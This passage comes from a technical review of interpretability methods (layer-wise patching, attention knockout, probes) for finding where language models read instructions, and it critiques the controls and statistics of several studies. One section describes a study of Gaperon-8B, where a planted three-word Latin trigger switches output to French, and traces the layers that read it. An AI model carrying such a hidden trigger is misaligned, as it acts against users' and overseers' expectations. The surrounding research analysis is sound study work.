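The rise after the onset is expected, because the content has to arrive before a patch can transfer it. The low peak is hard to reconcile with the architecture. The model predicts from the final vector at the answer position, so copying that vector from the source run must produce the source answer, just as replacing the keyword's input vector does. The last-token curve should therefore end as high as the keyword curve begins. It may fall short because the sweep stopped before the final layer's output, or because the patched token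 wasn't the true answer position, for instance if a chat template added tokens after it. Until these are ruled out, the low peak is poor evidence that the last token carries less of the instruction.

If patching the last token before the final layer has only a weak effect, the reason could be that the tokens between the keyword and the last token still hold the base request, and the last token keeps attending to them in later layers. Patching the last token and those intermediate tokens together would test this.

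### Which part of the rule changed

In Key-Value and Quote Attribution, the changed word is the rule's *argument*, meaning the field to return or the place to look for. The *operation* is the same in both prompts, so patching can't trace it. Only Letter Selection changes something like an operation, since "first" and "last" require handling the same word differently. A model might determine the operation ("return a value") and the argument ("glyph") in quite different layers.

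The two-hop result is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason. In the published examples, only the word that selects the field or place differs, while the second step ("return its first letter") is fixed. The patch therefore measures how many layers the selector's information has to stay at its token, which a second step probably wouldn't change. A test of whether a longer procedure moves the onset would also change "first letter" to "last letter" in the second step and patch that word at each layer.

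### A control that cannot fail

As a negative control, Pola and Balasubramanian patched tokens in the material that were identical in both prompts and matched the keyword span in length and position. The flip rate was zero in every layer. They intended the control to rule out flips caused by token position, general attention patterns or the scale of the inserted vectors.

This result can't rule out any of these because, like the two ends of the curve, it checks only the code. The material comes before the keyword in every prompt, so under the causal mask its states are the same in both runs, and the patch replaces each vector with an identical one. The flip rate would be zero even if inserting any different vector at that position scrambled the model's output.

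An informative control has to insert a state that really differs from the one it replaces. The running example allows several:

- **Same request, different record.** Take the state at "glyph" from a prompt whose record reads "glyph: omega" and "fruit: lemon". The patched run may answer "sigma" or, if the token already holds the retrieved value, "omega". If it answers "orange", the disturbance alone can cause flips.
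- **A third field.** Add "metal: iron" to the record and take the state from "field: metal". This should produce "iron", and any "orange" answers give a base rate to subtract.
- **An irrelevant difference.** Put a line reading "note: red" between the record and the field line, and patch in "blue" from a matching prompt. The patched word now stands after the material, and its states differ between the runs, but the answer should stay "sigma".

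*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models use sentence structure, subtracts such a base rate. It patches in states from both correct and deliberately wrong source sentences and reports the difference between their success rates. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the difference was +0.37 at layer 26 but −0.05 at layer 20, where the wrong sources did slightly better than the correct ones. Any success of the correct sources at layer 20 is therefore not evidence that their content was transferred. Thavarasa and Sukumar inserted states from unrelated items at the last token. These flipped about 4% of answers, while the state that reversed the comparison flipped nearly 100%, so general disruption probably doesn't explain their main result. The Llama experiments have no comparable figure, but the sharp fall after the onset is evidence against the idea that any foreign state at the keyword flips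 the answer.

### Instructions to robots

Layer-by-layer patching also works when the output is a movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots from camera images and a written task. In both, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate action module turns the result into movements. Wulff and Cangelosi patched the layers of the action module rather than the instruction's tokens, so their curves show where the instruction influences the movement, not when its words stop mattering. Because the action module has the same positions whatever the instruction's length, the two instructions don't have to line up token by token.

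They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks and altered the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms ("mug" with "drinking vessel"), reversing directions ("left" with "right"), naming an object absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then restored states from the run with the original instruction and measured how the error between the predicted and demonstrated movements changed.

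To cover all layers cheaply, they first used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient of the error $E$, the rate at which it changes with each internal state:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \left(x^{\ell}_{\text{original}} - x^{\ell}_{\text{altered}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{x^{\ell}_{\text{altered}}} E .$$

This estimate needs two ordinary runs and one gradient computation, regardless of the number of layers. By this estimate, reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, at layer 1 in π0.5 and at layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect in GR00T as using a synonym. If a model relies on the noun, replacing "mug" with "trombone" should have a much larger effect than replacing it with a synonym. However, both models had already trained on these ten tasks, so the scene alone may often have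 been enough to identify the task.

Wulff and Cangelosi repeated the measurement with exact patching on selected layers. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, exact patching gave a negative effect where the estimate had given the largest positive one. The approximate layer profile for π0.5 therefore deserves little trust. For a one-word rule in a text model with a few dozen layers, exact patching takes little enough compute that the shortcut is unnecessary.

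The choice of measure also limits what we can conclude about understanding from the robot results. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every movement with the original demonstration, so a robot told to use the right-hand plate instead of the left-hand one would score a large error even if it obeyed. As they point out, their experiments show that the instruction influences the movement, but not whether the model interprets it correctly. A minimal pair with a known correct answer for each instruction avoids this problem, because the patched output can then be checked against the answer that the other instruction requires.

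## Moving an instruction's summary into a prompt that lacks it

In the Llama experiments, both prompts contained a rule, so a patch only had to replace one request with another. The filler-token test is harder because the base prompt has no instruction. For example, the answer to the query "sparrow" should be "brown" if the instruction is to state an animal's typical colour, and "yes" if it is to state whether the animal can fly. A filler token alone doesn't indicate which task to do, so the state copied from the end of the instruction has to supply the task.

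A successful patch also supports the hypothesis that the model summarises the instruction before it processes the query, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call *eager* processing. The instruction's last token cannot attend to the query, so its state is the same whatever the animal is. The alternative hypothesis, *just-in-time* processing, is that the model works out the task while it processes the query, by attending back to the instruction's words.

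### The filler-token test

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used OLMo-2, an open model family with a published version from each stage of training. They compared the base model, a version trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and one trained further on preferences between answers, each in two sizes, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Two pairs of tasks shared their queries. Given an adjective, the model had to produce either its comparative or its antonym, and given an animal, either its colour or whether it can fly. Four more tasks came from the BigBench benchmark: interpreting metaphors, interpreting indirect answers, counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

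They saved the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark after every layer. They then ran the model on the filler token followed by the query, replaced the filler's state in one layer or in two, and measured the gain in the right answer's reciprocal rank:

$$\tilde{x}^{\ell}_{\text{filler}} = x^{\ell}_{\text{end}}(S), \qquad f(\ell) = \mathrm{RR}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{RR}_{\text{filler}} .$$

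They call the copied states *instruction vectors*. The heatmaps in the main text are rescaled, which makes small gains look large, but the appendix gives the raw values. These are the best results for the 1B models, whose layers are numbered 0 to 15:

| Task | Base | Supervised | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 (layers 1 and 14) | 0.14 (layer 3) | 0.13 (layers 3 and 14) |
| Comparative | 0.08 (layer 1) | 0.08 (layer 0) | 0.07 (layer 0) |
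| Colour | 0.15 (layers 6 and 13) | 0.11 (layers 3 and 13) | 0.12 (layers 0 and 13) |
| Ability to fly | 0.17 (layers 4 and 8) | 0.05 (layers 3 and 7) | 0.04 (layers 3 and 7) |

A gain of 0.17 is equivalent to moving the right answer from far down the list to first place on about one item in six. On the flying task, making "yes" and "no" the two most likely words would be enough to give the right one a reciprocal rank of at least 0.5. So the copied states carry usable information, but they are a poor substitute for the instruction. Patching three layers helped a little more, with a best gain of 0.22. In the 7B models, the largest gain on these four tasks was 0.13, and the gain on the colour task never exceeded 0.02. On the BigBench tasks, the post-trained 1B models gained at most 0.01.

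The answer's logit did not always change in the same direction as its rank. When the 1B base model counted objects, patching raised the logit by up to 8.7 without improving the rank. On antonyms, every patch lowered the logit by at least 5.4, although the rank improved. Logit shifts shared by all tokens probably explain both results. The paired tasks give the same query two different answers, so one could instead measure the difference between the answers' logits ("brown" minus "yes"), which such shifts do not affect.

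### When two layers do more than their sum

On the flying task, patching layers 4 and 8 of the base model together gained 0.17, while no single layer gained more than 0.05. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this *superadditivity*:

$$f(i,j) \ge f(i) + f(j).$$

They report that it held to a significant degree in all models and tasks. They infer from this that the states interact non-linearly, and that testing one component at a time can underestimate the states' importance.

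The averages don't support such a general claim. On the colour task, layers 6 and 7 of the base model gained 0.14 together, compared with 0.11 and 0.10 separately. In four of the twelve cells of the table above, a single layer did as well as the best pair.

The significance tests don't settle the matter either, because they seem to compare a share between 0 and 1 with 50, as if the share were a percentage. With 100 items, this comparison gives a t-value of −985 for a share of 0.50 and −4,901 for a share of 0.99, and both values appear in the tables. Any share would look overwhelmingly significant in this test. The printed values imply that the inequality held on 57 of 100 items for layers 4 and 8 in the base model. For layers 3 and 7, one of the paper's own examples, it held on only 39 in the supervised model. Ties also count as successes, so a layer that adds nothing passes on every item.

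When two patches together gain more than the sum of their separate gains, the cause may be that the gains are measured in reciprocal rank. Suppose the right answer is in second place, 1.5 logits behind the leader, and each patch adds exactly 1 to its logit. Either patch alone leaves the answer second and gains 0, while both together make it first and gain 0.5, even though their effects on the logit are additive. If the answer were only 0.5 logits behind, either patch alone would gain 0.5 and so would the pair, which is less than the sum. *Discourse on measurement* describes the same problem in psychology, where two influences with additive effects on memory strength can seem to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall. Heimersheim and Nanda find that most patching effects are additive in logits, which makes the logit difference the natural scale for testing an interaction.

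The base model shows interactions of both signs, on the flying and colour tasks, but this doesn't rule out reciprocal rank as the whole explanation. *The geometry of G × E*, a genetics paper, proves that a convex rescaling (one whose slope never decreases) can only create interactions of one sign. Reciprocal rank isn't convex in the logit, however, because it stops rising at first place. It can produce either sign by itself, as the invented example shows.

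Raw logits can satisfy the inequality for an equally uninteresting reason. In the base model's antonym task, patching layer 3 lowered the answer's logit by 5.4, patching layer 1 lowered it by more than 6.4, and patching both lowered it by 5.6. This counts as superadditive because −5.6 is greater than the sum of the separate effects, which is below −11.8, but only because two harmful patches together did about as much harm as one.

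### Drift at the filler token

Another possible explanation is that the second patch corrects drift that occurs after the first. In the source run, the instruction's last token can attend to the instruction in every layer. A filler token patched in layer 4 has no instruction to attend to, so its state may drift from that of the source run as later layers update it. Patching layer 8 as well replaces the drifted state with the source run's state at that layer.

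The filler stands before the query and cannot attend to it. From layer 8 up, its states are therefore exactly the same whether or not the experimenter also patched layer 4. The two inserted states never meet at the filler token, and can only combine through the query tokens, which attend to the filler at different depths:

| Patched layers | What query tokens can read in layers 4 to 7 | What they can read from layer 8 up |
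|---|---|---|
| None | Filler | Filler |
| 4 | Instruction state, starting to drift | Instruction state, drifted further |
| 8 | Filler | Fresh instruction state |
| 4 and 8 | Instruction state, starting to drift | Fresh instruction state |

Suppose these reads simply add up. Let $e$ be the gain from reading the instruction state in layers 4 to 7, $l$ the gain from reading the fresh state from layer 8 up, and $d$ the effect of reading the drifted state there instead. Then

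$$f(4) = e + d, \qquad f(8) = l, \qquad f(4,8) = e + l,$$

and the pair exceeds the sum by $-d$. It looks superadditive whenever the drifted state does harm, without any interaction between the layers. If $e$, $l$ and $d$ were 1, 2 and −1 logits, for instance, layer 4 alone would gain nothing, layer 8 alone would gain 2, and the pair would gain 3.

One extra run would tell these explanations apart. The experimenter patches layer 4 and then puts the filler's ordinary state back in layer 8, which measures $e$ without $d$. If the pair's gain in logit difference equals this gain plus that of layer 8 alone, the excess came from drift. If the pair's gain is still larger, the query tokens benefit from having both reads. The extreme case is what Heimersheim and Nanda call an AND circuit, in which restoring either part alone has no effect. Patching every layer from 4 up would show how much effect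 the summary has when it doesn't drift.

Under either explanation, a scan that patches one layer at a time can make a state look unimportant even though it matters in the original run, where the layers around it are intact.

### Tracing paths without patching

Because Bigoulaeva and colleagues distrust methods that assume additive effects, they also developed one that doesn't intervene. A feed-forward block is non-linear, but if it uses ReLU units, each unit is either on or off for a given input. The block then acts as a linear map,

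$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = W_2 D W_1 x,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for the others. Treating normalisation in a similar way, and holding the attention weights at their observed values, turns the run into a sum of linear paths. Each path leads from one prompt token through particular attention heads to the answer position.

There are too many paths to examine them all, so they followed only the token each head attended to most, and later the top two or three. They kept the paths that on their own ranked the right answer among the top 100 tokens. This search may miss important paths because attention weight is an unreliable guide to influence, as the head Xu and colleagues constructed shows.

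In the 1B models, more of these paths generally started at the instruction's final punctuation mark than at nearby tokens. The flying task, whose instruction has a second sentence asking for "yes" or "no", was an exception. There, more paths started at the full stop after the first sentence than at the final one. This fits the idea that the model summarises a request as soon as it is complete.

They then compared which heads lie on these paths in the two adjective tasks. In the supervised model, the overlap (shared heads divided by all heads active in either task) was 0.95 in layers 0 to 2, 0.33 in layers 6 to 9 and 0.73 in layers 10 to 15. They conclude that similar early circuits build the summary, which then activates different circuits in later layers.

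The evidence that the summary selects the later heads is weak. A path counts only if it favours the right answer, and the two tasks have different right answers, so the later heads could differ even if the summary selected nothing. The early overlap may reflect the shared wording of the instructions and the full stop at the end of both. When the search followed the top two tokens, the overlap in layers 6 to 9 rose to 0.67. The linear maps describe only the run they were computed from, and cannot be used to predict the effect of another summary. A direct test would replace the comparative instruction's state with the antonym instruction's, keep the adjective the same, and check whether the later heads and the answer both change.

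### Evidence for just-in-time processing

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, reached a different conclusion with prompts that convey a task through examples. A typical prompt had eight solved questions, such as "true" with the answer "false" for an antonym task, followed by a new query. The researchers copied the model's state at the colon just before the answer into the same place in a prompt with only the query. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this worked well for 12 of 14 simple tasks, and it worked better when more examples preceded the copied state. Two counting tasks didn't transfer well.

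They also copied states from earlier formatting tokens, such as "Q" and the colon after it, into the matching places. The model then answered almost nothing correctly in most tasks. Yet a linear classifier identified the task almost perfectly from all of these tokens, and it stayed accurate on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary. According to Li and colleagues, the model stays sensitive to the task throughout the prompt, but forms a state that can transfer the task only when an answer is due.

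The clearest support comes from prompts that combine several tasks. For the query "upper, Greece, artists", the examples called for an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so the answer was "lower, Athens, artistes". The state at the colon before the answer supported only the first task. Getting the next answer right required patching the comma before it with the state from the matching comma, which worked 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Patching in the colon's state instead worked less than 1% of the time. The matching comma's state barely helped with later answers.

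The colon after "Q" is the closest counterpart to the end of an instruction, because both come before the query. However, the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues counted only exact answers, which could easily miss a gain of 0.05 in reciprocal rank. In their experiments, moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon just before the answer partly restored the task, so the earlier state holds some usable information that the model doesn't pick up well from its original place. Their prompts also contained no written instructions, and Davidson and colleagues found that models use different, though overlapping, attention heads for instructions and examples.

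A model may well use both strategies. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studied prompts that ask for the item in a list that meets some condition. When the question came before the list, the model marked matching items as it read them. When the question came after the list, the model mostly carried the condition forward and picked out the item at the end. Some of this later filtering remained active when the question came first, so the two processes ran in parallel. This suggests that in the running example, where the request follows the record, the model may do much of the work late in the prompt.

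### What paraphrases reveal about meaning

If the state at the end of an instruction represents its meaning, differently worded versions should produce similar states. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write 200 paraphrases of each instruction. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal states which of the eight tasks a paraphrase described. The probe was more than 98% accurate for every task, in both base and post-trained models. The states therefore distinguish the tasks across many wordings, even without post-training.

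The probe may still be relying on particular words, since most paraphrases of the antonym instruction probably contain "antonym" or "opposite" and few paraphrases of the other instructions do. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that probes can score highly by memorising word identities, and that researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to detect this. One could train the probe on paraphrases that contain "antonym" and test it on ones that contain neither "antonym" nor "opposite". Testing it on near misses, such as "give a word that is not its opposite", would also help.

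*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of causal reasoning, sets a stricter standard, under which a state encodes an answer only if the probe's reading reverses on a minimal pair and control directions score no better than chance. Sun and colleagues instead converted their instruction vectors into scores for words in the vocabulary, and they conclude that the vectors are more than a residue of the prompt's text. This is evidence against one simple form of word storage, but a state could hold the wording in a form that this conversion doesn't reveal.

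Even a probe that tracked meaning perfectly would show only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

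The parts of a network that group inputs by meaning can even differ from the parts that most affect the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented relations such as "antonym" in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They compared the attention heads whose outputs grouped by relation across these formats with the heads that most affected the answer. The top five of each kind had no head in common in any of four models. Vectors built from the heads that most affected the answer also encoded the prompt format. When Opiełka and colleagues extracted such a vector from multiple-choice antonym prompts and added it after "salty", the probability of an opening bracket rose by 53 percentage points. A vector from the heads that grouped by relation instead raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

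For written instructions, the corresponding test is to patch paraphrases rather than classify them. Patching the state from "give the word that means the reverse" into the filler token should produce the same answers as patching the state from "state its antonym", and different answers from patching the state from an instruction to give the comparative.

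## Blocking attention to the instruction

The filler-token experiments show that the state at the end of an instruction can supply some information about the task by itself. They don't show whether a model running on the full prompt uses that state, reads the instruction's words directly, or does both. Attention knockout can test the direct reads by blocking them in chosen layers, and if the answer stays the same, the model didn't need those reads.

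### What a block does inside a head

To stop position $t$ from reading position $i$, the experimenter adds minus infinity to the attention score between them before the softmax:

$$A'_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + m_{ti}\right), \qquad m_{ti} = \begin{cases} -\infty & t \in \mathcal{T},\; i \in \mathcal{S} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here the token positions in $\mathcal{T}$ cannot attend to the tokens in $\mathcal{S}$. As with the causal mask, a blocked token gets no weight, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. Suppose a head at the answer position of the running example attends to only three tokens, and each value is a single number instead of a vector. The numbers are invented.

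| Token | Exponential of its score | Value | Normal weight | Weight with "glyph" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sigma" in the record | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| "glyph" in the field line | 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "word" in the closing line | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| **Head's output** | | | **3.7** | **1.75** |

If $w$ is the normal weight of the blocked token, $v$ its value, and $o$ and $o'$ the head's output before and after the block, then

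$$o' - o = w\,(o' - v).$$

In the table, this is 0.6 × (1.75 − 5) = −1.95. The block changes the output a lot only if the head puts substantial weight on the token and the token's value differs from the average of the others. Blocking "glyph" barely changes the output of a head that ignores "glyph" but would attend strongly to "fruit", like the one Xu and colleagues constructed. Replacing "glyph" with "fruit" could still change that output completely, so knockout can't replace patching.

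The block also more than doubles the attention weight on the other two tokens. If an answer becomes more likely under the block, the instruction may have been making it less likely, or the extra weight on the record may have caused the increase.

Implementations differ in what they do with the blocked token's attention weight. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax and rescaling the other weights is equivalent to adding minus infinity to the token's score before the softmax. Without rescaling, the output in the example would be 0.7. A third method sets the token's key and value to zero. The token's score is then 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the token gets a weight of 0.2 but contributes nothing, and the output is 1.4. All of these methods remove the content of "glyph", but they change the head's output by different amounts.

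### Readers, sources, layers and phases

In the running example, the experimenter can stop either the answer position alone or every token after the field line from attending to that line. The narrower block still lets the closing line copy the request and pass it to the answer position. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose among options with names and descriptions, defines ten such combinations of attending and source positions. One of them stops each option's marker from attending to the question.

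The choice of layers determines what a result can mean:

| Layers blocked | If the answer changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One | The read in that layer was necessary | The layer doesn't read the rule, or other layers make up for it |
| A sliding window | Some read in the window was necessary | Reads outside the window are enough |
| From a layer onward | Some read in those layers was necessary | Reads below that layer are enough |
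| Up to a layer | Some read in those layers was necessary | Reads above that layer are enough |
| All | These readers need some direct access | They don't need direct access at all |

Studies often block attention across a window of consecutive layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses windows for this reason. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) blocks attention to the instruction in multimodal models in windows of three layers, and reports similar results with other widths. A wider window blocks more redundant reads of the instruction but makes it harder to tell which layers they occur in.

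The effect of a block also depends on when it is applied. A language model first processes the whole prompt, storing the keys and values of every token, and then generates its reply one token at a time. The model predicts a one-token answer at the last prompt token, so blocking attention during prompt processing is enough. In a longer reply, every generated token could still attend to the instruction unless the block continues during generation. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images mislead vision-language models, blocks attention only during prompt processing, while *VLA-Trace* tests the two phases separately. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning tokens may already carry information from the instruction. *CASE* (2026) proves that blocking attention from the answer tokens to the instruction therefore removes only the direct path.

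### Bracketing the layers where reading happens

Two sweeps together can locate the layers where the model needs to attend to the instruction. The first blocks attention to the instruction from layer $\ell$ onward, to find the lowest $\ell$ at which the block is harmless. Before that layer, the model has already read everything it needs from the instruction. The second blocks attention up to and including layer $\ell$, to find the highest $\ell$ at which the block is harmless. The necessary attention occurs after the layer found by the second sweep and before the layer found by the first.

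The sweeps show where the necessary reads begin and end, but not that every layer in between takes part. They can even cross, as in the second row of this table for an invented eight-layer model:

| What the model needs | Blocking onward is harmless from | Blocking up to is harmless through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads in both layer 3 and layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 2 | Reading lies between 3 and 6 |
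| A read in either layer 3 or layer 6 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | The boundaries cross |

When the boundaries cross, the model can read the instruction at two or more points, and any one of them is enough. A sweep that blocks one layer at a time would show no effect in that case. In the first case, it would show an effect at layers 3 and 6 and none at layers 4 and 5.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, ran all three sweeps on Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers numbered from 0. During training, its developers had planted a trigger, a three-word, nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues measured the logits of typical French words minus those of typical English words. The median difference was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it.

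Blocking attention to the trigger from layer 0 upward kept the difference strongly negative no matter how few layers were blocked, so the first necessary read is in layer 0. Blocking only late layers had no effect, but extending the block to earlier layers gradually weakened the French signal until layer 17. The sweeps therefore place the reading between layers 0 and 17, and Kulumba and colleagues describe these two layers as critical.

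The evidence for layer 17 is weaker than the evidence for layer 0. Patching the layer's attention output restored 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Removing that output, or blocking the layer's heads one at a time, did not reduce the French signal enough to establish the layer's role, which Kulumba and colleagues call unclear. Their patching experiments indicate that most of the signal reaches the answer position in layers 3 to 7.

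The layer 0 result has more than one possible explanation. The experiment zeroed the trigger's keys and values, which hides the trigger from every later token, including later tokens within the trigger itself. The model may need layer 0 to combine pieces of words before the answer position reads anything. Repeating the sweep while blocking only the answer position's attention to the trigger would test this. The trigger is also a fixed phrase whose effect the model learned in training. A written rule has words the model must interpret, so the model could read it at quite different layers.

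### The first sweeps on written instructions

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) used the onward sweep on translation between English and French. Their prompts could contain an instruction ("Translate English to French:"), five example translations, and then a new sentence. They used the labels "Q:" and "A:" to avoid hinting at the task. They tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLOOM 3B, Llama-7B and its chat version, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

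They found three phases. Blocking from a very early layer left the score near zero, and starting the block slightly higher made almost no difference. In the middle layers, each step up raised the score sharply, with jumps of more than 20 BLEU points. Above these layers, the score levelled off close to that of the unblocked model. They concluded that the model recognises the task in the middle phase and no longer needs the instruction or examples afterwards.

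The plateau began around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo and between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM. For Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, Sia and colleagues give layers 13 to 15 in one passage. In another, they give layer 18 for translation into French and layer 14 for translation into English. The chat version levelled off at about the same layers as the original.

This plateau under knockout corresponds to the onset that Pola and Balasubramanian found by patching. An advantage of blocking attention is that it doesn't insert a competing request, which the original request could outweigh.

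Sia and colleagues never blocked attention to the instruction alone, so we learn less from their experiment about the instruction than about the examples. They always blocked the examples, and either omitted the instruction, left it accessible, or blocked it as well. Comparing the last two conditions shows what access to the instruction adds once the examples are blocked. GPT-Neo and BLOOM reached their normal score earlier when they could still attend to the instruction, although they could hardly translate at all when given an instruction and no examples. For these two models, blocking the instruction along with the examples gave much the same results as omitting it. The chat version of Llama did better than the original Llama when the block began early and the instruction stayed accessible, as one would expect from its training.

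Sia and colleagues also hid the sentence to be translated, to test whether the plateau marks the point where the model stops reading the whole prompt or only the part that identifies the task. With the whole prompt hidden, scores recovered at much higher layers, and GPT-Neo and Llama never reached their normal scores. However, the sentences were labelled "English:" and "French:", and such labels alone were enough for the Llama models to translate. The context was therefore partly redundant, which probably made hiding it look harmless at too early a layer and exaggerated the contrast.

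The expanded version of the study, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, replaces the Llama models with Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, and adds a better control that hides only the sentence to be translated. When Sia and colleagues hid the instruction and examples, the score rose from almost nothing to almost normal within a few layers, levelling off around layer 16 for translation into French and 13 for translation into English. When they hid the sentence instead, recovery began later and was much slower, often finishing only a few layers before the end. This supports the view that the models finish processing the task description before they finish processing the sentence.

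The expanded study also covers code generation. StarCoder2, a model trained for programming, showed the same sharp rise at layer 19 in its 3B version and at layers 20 to 23 in its 7B version. A Llama model that programmed poorly showed only a gradual rise. The number of examples hardly affected where the plateau began. Sia and colleagues have no explanation for why it begins at such different layers in different models. Neither version of the study blocks the instruction while leaving the examples readable, so the layer at which a model stops needing a written instruction is still unknown.

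### Blocking a condition or a system message

Two studies from 2026 block a more specific part of the prompt. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial profiles of people, with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The rules are only in the training data, but the prompt contains the token that makes a rule apply, here "Bob". The prompt ends with a phrase such as "works as a", so the next word either follows the rule or breaks it.

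The researchers stopped the last token from attending to the condition token in one layer at a time and rescaled the remaining attention weights. This made rule-breaking completions more likely, with the largest effect in the first layer and progressively smaller effects in later layers. The completions remained almost as grammatical as before. In the reverse experiment, the researchers copied the attention output at the last token from a prompt that triggered a rule into one that didn't. This made the rule's required word more likely, again mostly in early layers.

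The layer at which the models read the condition also depended on training. Some models saw 40% rule-breaking profiles throughout, while others saw a share that rose from 5% to 80%. All of them then trained only on rule-following profiles. Blocking attention in the first layer hurt the models that had started at 5% more. So even for the same rules, transformers don't always read a condition at the same layer. Bruijns and colleagues caution that the tasks are simplified and that it isn't clear how far the results extend to larger models.

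Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, used puzzles in which the model has to infer how coloured grids change. They blocked attention from the last position to the system message, the examples or the test grid, in sliding windows of five layers, and measured the change in the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens. In Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token, blocking attention to the system message around layers 5 to 9 sharply reduced the probability of the correct answer. Blocking it in layers 10 to 18 increased that probability.

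Nishat and colleagues describe this as exploratory, since it comes from one selected prompt, and they warn against comparing effect sizes between models. They interpret an increase as the removal of a competing signal, but the extra weight on the examples or the grid could also cause it. The collapse is also ambiguous, because a system message normally comes at the start of the prompt, where blocking attention can do damage unrelated to the message's content.

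### Is it the instruction, or the disruption?

Models aren't trained with attention to the instruction blocked. Blocking it can therefore lower accuracy by putting the network into an unfamiliar state, even if the model never needed the instruction.

Blocking attention to the prompt's first token can seriously distort a head's output. Many heads put most of their weight on this token when no other token is relevant, which is harmless as long as its value contributes little. If a head gives it 0.9 of its weight, blocking it multiplies every other token's contribution by ten. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that removing attention to the first token severely damaged performance on arithmetic problems, and they left it readable in all their experiments. The method that Nishat and colleagues describe makes no such exception, so the collapse they report may be partly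 due to the loss of this token. Exempting it, or putting a neutral line before the system message, would help to show whether it is.

Blocking isn't always so destructive. In Llama-3-8B, Mamidanna and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to anything but itself and the first token, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply on every arithmetic task with blocking in layer 15, and on all but two in layer 16. Blocking in most other layers made little difference. A drop limited to particular layers is evidence against general disruption, though those layers may also be unusually sensitive to disruption.

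The most direct control is to block other tokens in the same layers for the same reading positions. *Deneb-Vritra* treats this control as necessary because a knockout changes the computation and not the input. The control should block as many tokens as the instruction contains, and those tokens should receive about as much attention. The formula for one head shows that blocking ten tokens with a combined weight of 0.01 hardly changes the head's output, so it is a poor match for blocking ten instruction tokens with a combined weight of 0.4.

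When the block covers only some heads, random heads can serve as the control. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines how vision-language models read a letter from an image. When the 32 heads that normally read the letter were blocked, 88.2% of answers survived. Also blocking possible backup heads left 82.1% to 86.2%, while blocking random heads in place of the backup heads left 87.8% to 92.9%. The study treats these results as the same and finds that the backup comes from intermediate tokens that read the letter earlier. However, the two ranges don't overlap, so the possible backup heads may contribute slightly.

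Another check is whether the model can still do things that don't require the instruction. In the experiments by Bruijns and colleagues, for example, the model's grammar stayed intact. In the running example, the same block could be applied to a prompt whose record has only one field, which the model should still answer correctly without the request. With two fields, a model that is missing only the request should still give one of the two values, and would be right about half the time if it guessed evenly. Accuracy near zero, with many answers from outside the record, would suggest that the block had damaged more than access to the request. The errors in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* leaned towards the leftmost panel of the image, which looks more like a default choice than a breakdown.

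Blocking attention can also improve answers. *Back to the Question* counts how many errors caused by distracting images disappear when later tokens can't attend to those images. General damage to the model would rarely correct errors consistently.

### Milder replacements

Instead of hiding a token's content, the experimenter can replace it with something ordinary. Mamidanna and colleagues call their version *context-aware mean ablation*. They replace a token's state with its average over prompts of the same kind that have the same token in the same position:

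$$\tilde{x}_t^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^{\ell}(P) \;\middle|\; P_t = \text{the original token}\,\right].$$

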